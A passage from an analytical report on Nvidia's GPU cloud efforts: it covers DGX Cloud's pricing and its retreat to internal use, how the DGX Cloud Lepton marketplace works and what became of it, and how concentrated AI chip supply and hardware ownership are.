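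A backstop could therefore make a neocloud more willing to refuse doubtful customers, if the contract still lets it sell the empty capacity to Nvidia. But the backstop also gives Nvidia a reason to want those customers accepted, in addition to its interest as a shareholder in some of these companies. Nvidia could require customer checks as a condition of its support, but neither Nvidia nor any neocloud has disclosed such a condition.

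## Why did Nvidia build its own cloud and then pull back?

The most direct way for Nvidia to control the market for rented GPUs would be to rent them out itself, and it has tried. In March 2023 it launched DGX Cloud, which let companies rent a cluster by the month and use it through a web browser (Nvidia, 2023). Jensen Huang presented the service as a new stage in Nvidia's business, "offered directly by NVIDIA" but hosted by the largest cloud providers, TechPowerUp reported. Less than three years later, Nvidia had turned DGX Cloud over to its own engineers.

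### A cloud inside other companies' clouds

Nvidia offered DGX Cloud without building data centers for it. A cloud company such as Oracle bought and ran the equipment, including Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then leased the equipment back and rented it to business customers, along with its software and access to its AI experts, as Fitch explains. The customers came to Nvidia and paid the prices it set. The trade publication DCD called this arrangement "a cloud within a cloud".

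Nvidia could therefore profit twice from the same GPU, by selling the chip and then reselling its computing time. It had claimed that cloud companies earned $5 over four years for every $1 they spent on its GPUs. Through DGX Cloud, Nvidia could get a share of that income without building its own cloud, which DCD thought would cost tens of billions of dollars. DGX Cloud also gave Nvidia direct contact with the companies using its chips, which it lacks when it sells through server makers and cloud companies.

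Oracle was the first company to host Nvidia's cloud, and Microsoft and Google were due to follow. Amazon held out until late 2023 and was the last major cloud company to join, according to The Information. As part of the deal, Amazon said it would be the first cloud to offer Nvidia's new GH200 chips linked by Nvidia's own networking equipment. Early access may have helped persuade Amazon, though that is a guess.

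When DGX Cloud launched, UBS analysts estimated that it could grow to more than $10 billion in annual revenue. At the launch price, Nvidia would have needed to rent out about 180,000 GPUs around the clock to earn that much.

### What $36,999 a month bought

Prices started at $36,999 a month for an "instance", a server with eight GPUs. With 730 hours in an average month, that works out as:

$36,999 ÷ (8 × 730) = $6.34 per GPU-hour

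The starting price of $36,999 probably bought A100s, the previous generation, rather than H100s, because a starting price normally applies to the cheapest option. At the launch, DCD reported that each instance had eight GPUs of one type or the other. Both versions had 80 gigabytes of memory per GPU, so the advertised total of 640 gigabytes fits either. Nvidia did not name the chip when it opened the service to customers in July 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia steps back from DGX Cloud*, however, gives $36,999 as the price of an H100 instance.

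AIwire (2023) compared prices on that basis. Microsoft charged $19,854 a month for a cloud server with eight A100s, or $3.40 per GPU-hour, a little over half Nvidia's price. The comparison is slightly unfair to Nvidia, because Microsoft's A100s were the version with only 40 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's price also included its AI Enterprise software and Base Command Platform, a program for managing and monitoring training jobs.

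Even if the price was for H100s, it was high. A one-year H100 contract cost about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis's index. A monthly rental should cost more than a yearly one, but probably not twice as much.

At Nvidia's starting price, renting a cluster of 1,024 GPUs cost $4.7 million a month. The servers for an H100 cluster of that size cost about $35 million in 2024, equal to just over seven months' rent. Nvidia's offer made most sense for a company that needed a cluster briefly, couldn't get one elsewhere or didn't have engineers who knew how to run it.

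The business was also risky for Nvidia, which had multi-year agreements with cloud companies while its own customers rented by the month. Suppose a cloud company charged Nvidia $3.40 per GPU-hour, the same as Microsoft's public price. Nvidia would have had to keep 54% of the GPUs rented at $6.34 per hour to cover that charge. If competition then forced it to cut its price by 45%, it would have had to keep 98% of them rented. The rates Nvidia actually paid are not public, and it probably got a discount, but any reseller with fixed costs has this problem when market prices fall.

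### The hosts' dilemma

The hyperscalers hosted DGX Cloud and earned rent from it, but Nvidia was using their data centers to sell computing to the kind of business customers they wanted for themselves. Amazon had the most to lose. Its cloud division brought in more than 60% of the company's operating income in early 2025, according to Fitch.

The large cloud companies were also Nvidia's most important customers. Nvidia reported that they accounted for about half of its $41.1 billion of data center revenue in the quarter to July 2025. That roughly $20 billion in one quarter was twice what UBS thought DGX Cloud might earn in a year, so a small drop in their orders could have cost Nvidia more than the service was worth.

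At the same time, the cloud companies were trying to become less dependent on Nvidia by designing their own chips. Amazon has Trainium and Inferentia, Google has TPUs and Microsoft has Maia. Amazon might persuade a customer who came to it directly to use Trainium, but one who came through DGX Cloud would be using Nvidia GPUs.

Alexis Bjorlin, who ran DGX Cloud, rejected the idea that the service was a Trojan horse and repeatedly called it a "deep partnership" when speaking to DCD in 2024. Bjorlin said that Nvidia adapted the service to each host and forced nothing on them, and that customers usually knew which cloud they wanted because their data was already there. Nvidia did not recommend a cloud, Bjorlin said, but it could tell customers where it expected the best performance. A host might reasonably see little difference between that and a recommendation.

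Roy Illsley, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Fitch that the hyperscalers' own AI services were not well developed when demand took off, and that Nvidia gave them something to offer. This reason to take part weakened as their services improved. They don't seem to have been enthusiastic about DGX Cloud, since DCD found in 2024 that none of them promoted it on their own websites.

### The retreat

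Nvidia first hinted publicly that it was changing course in its financial filings. In its report for the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia wrote that it expected to use its cloud agreements mainly for research and development, "as well as our DGX Cloud offerings". On August 27, in commentary on the next quarter, its finance chief wrote of new agreements "to support our research and development efforts" and did not mention DGX Cloud.

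This was weaker evidence than some of the coverage implied. The earlier wording also mentioned research first, and the August commentary described only the newly added agreements. Nvidia dropped the sentence about DGX Cloud from its full quarterly report, but it had shortened the whole note that used to contain that sentence, combining several kinds of commitment into one total. The report still listed "DGX Cloud computing services" among Nvidia's products.

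The Information gave a clearer account in September in *Nvidia Steps Back From Cloud Effort to Compete with AWS*. Citing one person with direct knowledge, it reported that Nvidia was making less effort to attract businesses and planned to use DGX Cloud mainly for its own researchers. Tom's Hardware's summary said most of the capacity was already going to internal research.

The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research* reports other insiders' claims that demand had stayed low, partly because DGX Cloud cost more than ordinary clouds. Nvidia had resold some capacity to companies such as the drugmaker Amgen and the software company ServiceNow. The Decoder also writes that Nvidia had invested about $13 billion in renting back its chips, but this is probably the amount Nvidia had promised to pay in future. Nvidia's cloud agreements stood at $10.6 billion in April, and its total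 commitments rose by about $2.3 billion the next quarter, which it attributed to new cloud agreements.

Nvidia denied that it had changed its strategy. Bjorlin said that DGX Cloud was fully booked and would keep growing. According to Zhitong's *NVIDIA is reported to internalize DGX Cloud* (2025), Bjorlin also said, "Our external strategy has not changed", and added that both Nvidia's researchers and its customers needed a lot of computing power.

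The denial doesn't contradict the main claim, because a service can be fully booked when its owner's researchers are using most of it. Nvidia had not closed DGX Cloud to outsiders, since it updated its terms for customers on September 10, around the time of the report (Nvidia, 2025).

Three months later, Nvidia moved the cloud team into its engineering organization under Dwight Diercks, who oversees software engineering, and reassigned Bjorlin. Telecom Live's *Nvidia may have just admitted that it cannot take Amazon* reported these changes, citing The Information's account of internal memos. Some other executives left. Tom's Hardware reported that the team's new work included developing AI models, checking software and testing new GPU designs.

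Nvidia most likely reorganized its cloud division in the week of December 15, 2025. The Information reported that the change happened "last week", and TechRadar's *Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition* also places the executive changes in mid-December. Gulzar (2025), in *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Reorganizes Cloud Division*, gives the week of Tuesday, December 23, which is when news of the change appeared.

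### What Nvidia has confirmed

By June 2026, Nvidia's product page described DGX Cloud as its "internal cloud environment". Nvidia uses it to develop open AI models, test new system designs and run its own AI services. This confirms that Nvidia pulled back, but not why.

| Question | Nvidia's public account | The Information's reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who is DGX Cloud for? | Customers and its own researchers in September 2025; internal use by June 2026 | Mainly Nvidia's researchers, as of September 2025 |
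| Was demand weak? | No, the service was fully booked | Yes, partly because of the price |
| Did Nvidia reorganize the team? | Its DGX Cloud page does not mention it | Yes, in mid-December 2025 |
| Was Nvidia competing with Amazon's cloud? | No, the hosts were partners | Yes, and it then backed away |

The September report cited a single source for its central claim. The December report is stronger because it drew on several people and an internal memo. Nvidia's later description of the service is consistent with both reports.

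Nvidia stopped selling this capacity but kept renting it for its own use. Those cloud agreements had grown to $29 billion by July 2026.

The most common explanation for the retreat is that Nvidia wanted to stop annoying its largest customers, the hyperscalers. Tom's Hardware argues that keeping them dependent on its GPUs was worth more to Nvidia than cloud revenue. The figures support this, but it is still a commentator's inference about Nvidia's motives. All the major hyperscalers had also taken part in DGX Cloud since 2023, so they had not made it impossible to run. Nvidia went on to invest billions of dollars in CoreWeave and Nebius, which compete with the hyperscalers, so any effort to keep the hyperscalers happy was selective.

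Two more ordinary reasons have better evidence. First, DGX Cloud was expensive, and it became harder to sell in 2025 as GPUs became easier to get and Amazon cut its prices for H100s and A100s by up to 45%. Second, Nvidia's own researchers needed more GPUs. The company's research spending on computing and infrastructure was 68% higher in the quarter to July 2025 than a year earlier. Whatever the market price, the researchers could use GPUs that Nvidia had already paid for but had no customers for.

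Philbert Shih, an analyst at Structure Research, likewise saw several causes, writing in *NVIDIA said to be focused less on DGX Cloud* (2025) that the change was "not a simple question of demand". The conflict with hyperscalers probably made it easier for Nvidia to give up a business that was already disappointing.

### What this means for a marketplace

DGX Cloud gave Nvidia more control over the people using GPUs than its shares, guarantees or certificates do. Nvidia had a contract with each customer and supplied the software that managed their work, so it was well placed to turn someone away. But the service terms let a customer open parts of the service to users of its own product. Nvidia knew it was dealing with ServiceNow, for example, but not necessarily who was using the software that ServiceNow ran on DGX Cloud.

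Nvidia's control also covered little of the market. A customer Nvidia refused could try to rent similar GPUs directly from Amazon or Microsoft, often for less. When Nvidia stopped seeking outside customers, it gave up much of this limited control.

A marketplace such as DGX Cloud Lepton avoids some of DGX Cloud's problems because Nvidia doesn't have to rent GPUs in advance and hope to resell them at a profit. But a cloud company still has reason to worry about sending its customers through a supplier that has competed with it and might do so again. Those customers may come to think of Nvidia as their provider, and Nvidia may learn which of them are worth pursuing.

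Nvidia made up for this with DGX Cloud by paying the hosts rent whether or not it found customers. A marketplace that pays only when someone rents a machine gives hosts less reason to accept the risk. Google, which had agreed early to host DGX Cloud, was not among the companies Nvidia announced for Lepton in May 2025.

Neoclouds depend more on Nvidia than Google does, so they may find it harder to refuse. But they can take part by listing only a few spare machines and keeping their best customers and largest clusters to themselves.

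## How does DGX Cloud Lepton connect developers to partners' GPUs, and what has become of it?

DGX Cloud Lepton grew out of Lepton AI, a startup that owned no data centers. Yangqing Jia and Junjie Bai, two former researchers at Meta's AI lab, founded the company in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia close to acquiring AI cloud provider Lepton AI in nine-figure deal* (2025) reports that they had helped develop PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, and that two venture capital firms led the company's $11 million seed round. Lepton AI rented GPUs from other clouds and resold them to developers, according to Palazzolo's *Why Nvidia and CoreWeave Want to Buy AI Inference Startups*.

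Lepton AI dealt with its customers directly. Its *Node Groups* shows that in March 2025 users could create a group of machines from either Lepton's own supply or a cloud account they already had. Lepton AI charged them whenever their usage reached a set limit, and again on the first day of each month. A company that owned the GPUs probably did not need to know who was using them.

Nvidia bought Lepton AI in the spring of 2025 for several hundred million dollars, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA acquires Chinese GPU cloud startup Lepton AI* (2025). The startup had about 20 employees, and both founders moved to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis later put the price at $700 million, according to Zhidongxi's *曝贾扬清离开英伟达！公司去年48亿卖身* (2026).

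### The launch

Nvidia announced DGX Cloud Lepton in May 2025 at Computex, a trade show in Taiwan. The company promised developers access to "tens of thousands" of GPUs from a network of cloud companies. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces DGX Cloud Lepton for GPU Access across Multi-Cloud Platforms* (2025) lists ten of them: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Firmus, Foxconn, GMI Cloud, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale, SoftBank Corp. and Yotta. Under the plan, developers could choose a region and rent GPUs for short or long periods.

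Even 90,000 GPUs on Lepton would be fewer than Nscale plans to install for Microsoft in Texas, but Nvidia was offering Lepton's GPUs to any developer it admitted to the platform.

Alexis Bjorlin, then in charge of DGX Cloud, compared Lepton to Uber and Lyft, according to GIXtools' *Nvidia introduces 'ridesharing for AI' with DGX Cloud Lepton*. Like those services, Lepton matches supply with demand, in this case developers who need GPUs for a while and cloud providers that have them to spare. The comparison fits the business side less well. Uber sets the fare, takes the passenger's money and picks the driver, and Nvidia hasn't said publicly that it does any of these things on Lepton. Cloud providers can also have five-year contracts with their best customers, unlike Uber drivers.

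In June 2025 Nvidia added more companies, including Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, the French AI developer Mistral, the French cloud company Scaleway, and Together AI. Together AI had the same kind of business as Lepton AI, and Palazzolo had written that buying Lepton AI would put Nvidia in direct competition with Together AI.

To attract customers, Nvidia worked with four European venture capital firms to offer startups up to $100,000 each in Lepton credits, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia adds AWS, Microsoft Azure to DGX Cloud Lepton marketplace*. Companies with early access included the accounting firm EY and the AI developer Reflection. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, planned to use Lepton's GPUs for a service that rents training clusters to researchers. The service's first customers were to include an Italian genetics institute and Project Numina, which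 works on AI for mathematics.

### Which partners supplied GPUs?

A company on Nvidia's partner list didn't necessarily have machines ready to rent. The table gives the strongest public evidence for each of the 17 cloud companies named above or in Nvidia's launch post.

| Companies | Evidence that they had GPUs on Lepton |
|---|---|
| GMI Cloud | Its own announcement |
| Nebius, Nscale, Firebird, Fluidstack, Mistral, Scaleway, Together AI | Nvidia wrote that they had made GPUs available |
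| Amazon | Nvidia wrote the same, but a later press report disagrees |
| CoreWeave, Crusoe, Firmus, Foxconn, Lambda, Yotta | Nvidia called them existing partners |
| SoftBank, Microsoft | Announced as participants |

On May 19, the day Lepton launched, GMI Cloud (2025) announced that its GPUs were "now live" on the platform. For most of the other partners, the only evidence of participation is Nvidia's statement, in its post introducing Lepton to developers, that eight companies "have made" GPUs available. Amazon is one of the eight, but in September 2025 Tom's Hardware still described Amazon and Microsoft as "set to join".

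The disagreement over Amazon could be a mistake on one side, or it could come from different meanings of "available". In the same post, Nvidia wrote that developers could use partners' GPUs through "bring-your-own-capacity options". With these, a developer rents machines from a cloud as usual and then connects them to Lepton. A cloud could therefore be available on Lepton without setting aside any GPUs for it.

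Nvidia says Lepton helped Prima Mente, one of the companies with early access, build Pleiades, a model of chemical marks on DNA. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published how many GPUs each partner supplied, or how many of them developers rented.

### One job, from start to finish

Suppose a biology startup wants to use four servers with eight GPUs each to adapt a model to its own data. The startup first gets a workspace, its private area on Lepton. An administrator decides which colleagues can log in and how much computing each can use, and stores "secrets", such as the passwords that programs need to fetch data.

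Next the startup needs a node group. A node is a single server, and Nvidia's *Node Group* defines a node group as a dedicated set of nodes with one type of GPU. The machines can be ones the startup brings or ones Lepton manages. The startup must name the group when it submits a job, and Lepton then looks for free nodes within that group, rather than searching worldwide for the cheapest GPU as the comparison with Uber might suggest.

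The startup packs its program into a container image, a file that holds the program together with the other software it needs. The same image should run on any suitable server, which is what makes it practical to use several clouds. Nvidia's *DGXC-Lepton Job*, a guide for users of its Cosmos models, gives the steps in order:

1. Build the image on your own computer.
2. Upload it to a registry, an online store for images such as Docker Hub.
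3. Give Lepton the registry's details and any secrets the program needs.
4. List the node groups and check which nodes are free.
5. Send the launch command, naming the image, the secrets and the storage to use.

Before starting a long run, the startup would probably test its code in a development pod, an interactive session on a GPU server that a programmer can use through a browser notebook or an ordinary code editor. A pod is convenient for finding mistakes but wasteful for training, because the GPUs sit idle whenever the programmer pauses.

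The training would be a batch job, which runs unattended. The startup specifies how many processors and GPUs and how much memory it wants. Lepton uses gang scheduling, which starts all parts of a job together, and users can't turn this off, according to Nvidia's *Node Group Configuration*. Without gang scheduling, three servers might start early and sit idle while waiting for the fourth.

The startup can keep its data on disks inside each server or in a file system that all four servers reach over a network. The local disks are usually faster. But a result saved on only one server is hard to recover if that server fails, so long training runs usually save copies of their progress to shared storage.

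During the run, Lepton uses a program called GPUd to check the servers for signs of failing hardware, and it stops sending new work to a node that seems unhealthy. An administrator can also manually pause a node, force it to restart, or "drain" it, according to Nvidia's *Node Operations*. A graceful drain moves the current work to other nodes first, while an ordinary one ends it.

Once the model is ready, the startup can deploy it as an endpoint, an address that other programs send requests to. Lepton runs more copies of the model when requests increase and fewer when they drop.

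### What runs on whose machines

The work happens on the provider's servers, and Nvidia coordinates it from elsewhere. According to Nvidia, Lepton installs GPUd on a connected machine, along with containerd, which runs containers, and kubelet, which takes instructions from a central Kubernetes controller. It also installs Tailscale, which creates private connections between computers over the internet.

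| Part | Where it probably runs |
|---|---|
| Web page, workspace settings, central controller | Nvidia's managed service |
| Training job, development pod or endpoint | The provider's server |
| GPUd and kubelet | The provider's server |
| Container image | A registry that the customer chooses |
| Data and results | Disks in the server, or shared network storage |

"Probably" is needed because Nvidia published the list for machines that customers connect themselves, and GPUs supplied through Lepton may be set up differently. Nvidia also describes Lepton as fully managed but doesn't say whether the central controller runs on Nvidia's own computers or on ones it rents.

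With this design, Nvidia doesn't need to hold the startup's training data, only to know which workspace is using which nodes and how healthy those nodes are. Lepton also collects logs and records each user's commands, and a workspace's administrators can read both. Nvidia's public descriptions don't make clear how much of this its own staff can see.

### Bringing your own compute

BYOC, or bring your own compute, lets customers use Lepton's software on machines they already own or rent. The customer has to prepare each machine first. According to Nvidia's *BYOC Requirements*, it needs a recent version of the Ubuntu operating system, full administrator ("root") access, and permission for all outgoing network traffic. A server with eight GPUs needs at least two terabytes of memory and about five terabytes of disk space. Nvidia recommends removing existing copies of the software that Lepton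 installs, because they can make the setup fail.

An administrator then creates an empty node group and specifies its GPU type. The administrator can also share the group with other workspaces, according to Nvidia's *Create BYOC Node Group*, so one department of a company could lend machines to another.

Nvidia's *Add Machines* describes two ways to add machines to the group. In the first, the administrator enters the network addresses of up to ten machines at a time. Lepton produces a digital key for each, the administrator runs a command that makes the machine accept the key, and Lepton logs in and completes the setup. In the second, Lepton generates a command that works only for a limited time. Running it on the machine installs GPUd, which connects to the group from the machine itself. Either way, Lepton tests the machine and marks it "healthy" if it passes. The machine also has to pass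 Nvidia's test of how fast GPUs exchange data.

This gives Lepton a great deal of power over the machine while it is connected, since it can restart it and end the programs running on it. But the customer can take the machine back by releasing it from the group, which removes the software that Lepton installed. A customer with root access could also remove the software without asking. Nvidia's *Introduction to BYOC* mentions control of the physical hardware as one of the advantages.

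The GPU owner doesn't have to be a Lepton partner. Nvidia's requirements include instructions for machines on Microsoft's cloud, for example, and the customer can connect them whether or not Microsoft has listed any GPUs on the marketplace. The customer has already found the GPUs, agreed on a price and signed a contract with Microsoft, so Lepton only helps to manage them. Someone who uses only BYOC is therefore using Lepton as a software layer and doesn't gain access to any additional GPUs through it.

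### Who sets the price and who signs the contract?

The commercial terms are fairly clear for BYOC and surprisingly unclear for everything else.

| Question | GPUs supplied through Lepton | BYOC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the GPU price? | Reportedly the provider | The cloud that rents out the machine |
| Who has the contract for the GPUs? | Not public | The customer and that cloud |
| Who bills for the GPUs? | Not public | That cloud |
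| Who answers for a broken server? | Not public | That cloud, under its own contract |

Spheron's *DGX Cloud Lepton Pricing 2026*, the best evidence on prices, reports that Nvidia has no price list for Lepton and that customers pay whatever the partner charges. Spheron sells a competing service and uses the point to advertise its own published rates. Still, the claim would be easy to disprove if Nvidia had a public price list.

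Two summaries of the same Wall Street Journal report from the launch seem to disagree about Nvidia's role. ETCentric's *DGX Cloud Lepton* says developers would deal with Nvidia directly rather than through its cloud partners. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Launches GPU Marketplace to Broaden Access to Its Chips* says developers pick their own provider and Nvidia doesn't act as an intermediary. These could both be true if, for example, a developer opens an account with Nvidia, chooses Nebius from a list and then signs a contract with Nebius for the GPUs.

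Nvidia's general contract for cloud services doesn't settle whether Nvidia or its partner sells the GPUs to the customer. Under the contract, Nvidia provides a service for a fee, with the details in an order form. If that service includes partners' GPUs, Nvidia is the seller and the partner is its supplier. If it includes only Lepton's software, the customer would need a second contract with the partner. There seem to be no public terms written for Lepton.

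Some money may pass through Nvidia. A Lepton workspace has billing settings, which a pure introduction service wouldn't need. The startup credits also imply that Nvidia or someone else pays a provider when a startup spends them. But Nvidia might charge for its software and let the provider bill for the GPUs, or collect the whole amount and pass most of it on. It hasn't said whether it takes a commission.

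Responsibility for failures is just as uncertain. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the platform promises "enterprise SLAs". An SLA, or service level agreement, typically sets a minimum uptime and the compensation a customer gets if the service falls short. Nvidia doesn't specify the minimum there or name the company that would pay. A long outage could be expensive for the startup, because Nvidia and the provider might disagree over whether the provider's hardware or Nvidia's software was at fault.

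### Why a neocloud would join

The simplest reason is to earn money from idle GPUs. GPUs often sit unused between customers, and a marketplace can fill those gaps with short jobs. At $1.95 per GPU-hour, about the going rate when Lepton launched, the owner of a cluster of 1,024 H100s loses roughly $670,000 in rent if it is empty for two weeks, while still paying for the building and the loan.

Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted by ETCentric, described Lepton as Nvidia's way "to kind of be an aggregator of GPUs across clouds". A small neocloud with no sales team abroad could gain a lot from this, because Nvidia has a huge audience of developers, some of whom will never have heard of Firmus or Yotta.

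More than a dozen cloud companies signed up for Lepton to avoid losing market share, according to TipRanks' *Nvidia’s (NVDA) New Cloud Market Push Puts Partners on Edge*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. If developers did start renting GPUs through Lepton, a cloud that stayed away would lose them to rivals that had joined, and joining required little of it as long as it could choose which machines to list.

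Companies may also have found it awkward to refuse Nvidia, which decides who gets scarce chips. There is no public evidence that Nvidia tied chip allocation to joining Lepton, and at least one company did refuse.

### Why a neocloud would hold back

Parasail, a GPU cloud, turned down Nvidia's invitation because it didn't want to lose control of its customers, TipRanks reported. The Information described the invitation as "a difficult choice" for the smaller clouds, since Nvidia was moving into their business while asking for their help.

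Direct customers are worth more to a neocloud than the rent they pay by the hour, because it learns what they are building and when they will need more GPUs, and can offer a long contract at the right moment. But with Lepton as a single interface, Nvidia "in theory, knows more about what the customers want", an analyst told TechTarget for *Nvidia AI platform for cloud GPU providers widens supply*. The analyst also said that GPU clouds have their own developer communities, and that Lepton inserts Nvidia into them.

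Price comparison is the other danger. Nvidia's launch post describes choosing where to run a job by region, cost and performance, in the same working environment everywhere. Suppose two neoclouds offer H100s in the same country, and both have passed Nvidia's tests. The startup's container runs equally well on either, so the startup will usually choose the cheaper one. A neocloud gets little credit for excellent support until a customer has a problem.

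When asked why Nvidia was competing with its own partners, an executive said the company simply wanted to make GPUs easier to get around the world. That is plausible, because a commission on spare GPUs would add little to Nvidia's revenue. TipRanks reported that Jensen Huang expected even the company's whole cloud and software business to reach only $2 billion a year, a tiny amount beside its chip sales. Nvidia would gain much more if Lepton kept young companies on its chips and software. But losing a customer to Lepton would hurt a neocloud whatever Nvidia's motive.

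Both sets of reasons weakened during the 2026 shortage, because a neocloud with a waiting list doesn't need a marketplace to find customers and has few spare machines to list on one.

### The founder leaves

On June 29, 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Jia had left Nvidia, about a year after selling his company to it. The report suggested that Lepton had fallen short of Huang's expectations. It also said that Nvidia had promised to make Lepton's core software open source by 2026 and then dropped the plan.

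The news spread quickly, and some reports left out the caveats. Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute* treats the abandoned plan as the reason for Jia's departure. (Caffe is an earlier AI framework that Jia created.) Zhidongxi, however, describes both Lepton's failure and the open-source dispute as guesses about why Jia left. Jia did not confirm the departure when asked about it for Huxiu's *创始人贾扬清从英伟达离职，英伟达收购LeptonAI仅一年即决裂* (2026), and Jia's online profiles still listed Nvidia as employer.

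There is better evidence that Jia was doing other work. Earlier that June, the GPU cloud company Hyperbolic announced it had hired Jia as an adviser on GPU marketplaces and on running work across several clouds, which is very close to what Lepton does. Nvidia would be unlikely to let an employee advise such a similar business.

Huxiu also claims that Nvidia's managers had the team spend its time adjusting the user interface and never solved multi-tenancy, which means letting many customers share the same machines safely. This would be a serious weakness in a marketplace, because a developer who wants one GPU for an afternoon doesn't want to rent a server with eight, and a provider can't split the server among strangers unless the software keeps their work separate. Lepton's dedicated node groups are consistent with the claim, though plenty of customers prefer to have a server to themselves.

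Huxiu's summary also says that Lepton had more or less stopped serving outsiders by mid-2025, which is hard to believe. Nvidia was still adding partners and inviting developers to apply that June, and it has kept publishing instructions for users since. Huxiu may have meant a later date, or that few outsiders were using Lepton.

### Is Lepton still open?

Nvidia doesn't appear to have announced that it closed Lepton or its marketplace. Its published material about the service has changed, but less than a quick look at the newest pages would suggest.

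| Date | What Nvidia published |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | An invitation to apply for early access |
| June 2025 | Documentation with a chapter on BYOC and none on renting partners' GPUs |
| January 8, 2026 | The launch post again, without the early access program |
| March 2026 | A product page that mentions partners in the Lepton marketplace |
| August 2026 | Instructions that an Nvidia account manager creates managed node groups |
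| September 2026 | A product page that still mentions the marketplace and links to other Nvidia products |

Under the August instructions, a customer who wants GPUs supplied through Lepton has to wait for a technical account manager, an Nvidia employee assigned to that customer, to create the node group. Customers can create a group themselves, but it is empty until they add machines to it. None of the documented steps for setting up a group involves browsing a list of providers and comparing prices.

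Developers now go through an account manager, whereas users of the startup Nvidia bought could create a group from Lepton's supply themselves. The marketplace may never have been open to the public under Nvidia, so this change doesn't necessarily mean that Nvidia closed it in 2026. In the original version of its launch post, Nvidia asked developers to apply and said its staff would discuss computing needs with those it selected. The account manager could simply be a permanent version of that arrangement.

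In one respect, Nvidia's current documentation gives GPUs supplied through Lepton slightly more attention than the early documentation did. In June 2025 Nvidia listed BYOC as the only topic under "Compute". The current introduction tells customers they can "use managed infrastructure or bring your own".

Nvidia removed the early access program in January, and the note at the bottom of the post gives no reason. Nvidia may have opened Lepton to everyone, or it may have had enough testers. It may also have stopped looking for new users, which would fit with the reorganization of the cloud team about three weeks earlier. A sentence near the top of the post still describes Lepton as "now available for early access".

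Nvidia has changed its emphasis more clearly. At the launch it mostly advertised GPUs that developers didn't have yet. By December 2025 it was introducing Lepton as a platform that "brings your compute together", and the main heading on the September 2026 product page is "Build and Deploy AI Across Your Compute". Yet farther down the page Nvidia still describes a network of cloud providers and promises good performance from marketplace partners, in nearly the same words it used in March.

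At the end of the product page, Nvidia suggests DSX OS, its performance benchmarks and Cloud Functions as next steps. DSX OS is for companies that operate clouds, not developers who want to rent from them. The link alone doesn't show that DSX OS has replaced Lepton. None of the three most recent articles in Nvidia's *DGX Cloud* series, published between May 31 and November 2, 2026, is about Lepton. They cover DSX OS, Exemplar Clouds and restarting failed training runs.

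As of September 2026, Nvidia still presented Lepton as a working product, and customers had detailed instructions for connecting their own machines. The state of the marketplace is much harder to judge. It might be busy with customers who work through account managers, or it might have a handful of users and no spare GPUs to offer them. Nvidia could settle the question by publishing which partners currently have machines on Lepton and how many GPU-hours developers have rented there.

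## Has Nvidia made GPU rental more centralized?

Lepton is only one part of Nvidia's involvement in the rental market, and probably the smallest. Nvidia also makes most of the chips, finances some of the clouds and writes software for running them, but it owns almost none of the machines. An aggregator like Lepton can control the market effectively only if most capacity passes through it and users can't easily go around it. Nvidia's reach on both counts varies widely between layers of the market, so it helps to consider each layer separately.

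### Chip supply

To add up different chips, the research group Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, a chip's value in this unit is the number of 8-bit calculations it can do per second, divided by the H100's figure. Google's latest TPU can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The figures come from chip specifications, and real jobs can run faster or slower.

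Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the world's AI computing power in Epoch AI's data from January 2026. Its share of new chips was similar. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments for the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for five large chip designers. Google had 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei shared the other 13%.

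In the third quarter of 2026, Google's TPU shipments doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But the industry's quarterly sales have been growing too, doubling about every nine months. If that trend held, the industry sold about 9 million H100-equivalents that quarter, and Google's share was still about 22%.

Nvidia's share among neoclouds is probably well above 60%, because Google and Amazon have kept nearly all of their chips in their own data centers. Nobody seems to have published a figure.

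Chip supply is therefore the one layer where most capacity passes through Nvidia, and it does so only once, when Nvidia sells the chip. Nvidia can influence who gets new GPUs by choosing how to allocate them, but selling a chip doesn't let it see or stop what happens on the machine afterward. Nvidia also led in chips before it made most of its arrangements with neoclouds, so those arrangements can't have caused that lead.

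### Who owns the machines

Nvidia owns very little of the world's working AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports no sign that Nvidia runs its own chips on a large scale. The $21 billion of inventory Nvidia held at the end of 2025 was stock it had not yet sold or delivered. Nvidia rents hardware for its own research.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These figures include the chips that some of them design for themselves. The five companies owned about 60% of Nvidia's chips.

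CoreWeave was probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, including some still waiting for power. These are equivalent to about 850,000 H100s, or roughly 4% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the industry had sold by then. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined.

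So ownership did become more concentrated in 2024 and 2025, but in the hyperscalers' hands. Nvidia's more recent sales suggest that this trend is reversing. According to Tunguz, Nvidia's hyperscale revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 71% higher than a year earlier, while revenue from its other data center buyers was up 195%. Those rates imply that the other buyers' share of Nvidia's data center sales rose from about 31% to 44% in one year.

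That group includes more than neoclouds, and one year's purchases can't be compared directly with the stock of chips companies have built up since 2022. Still, the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's new GPUs has clearly fallen.

### Finance

Nobody publishes a total for the money that neoclouds raise, so the best evidence on Nvidia's share comes from individual companies.

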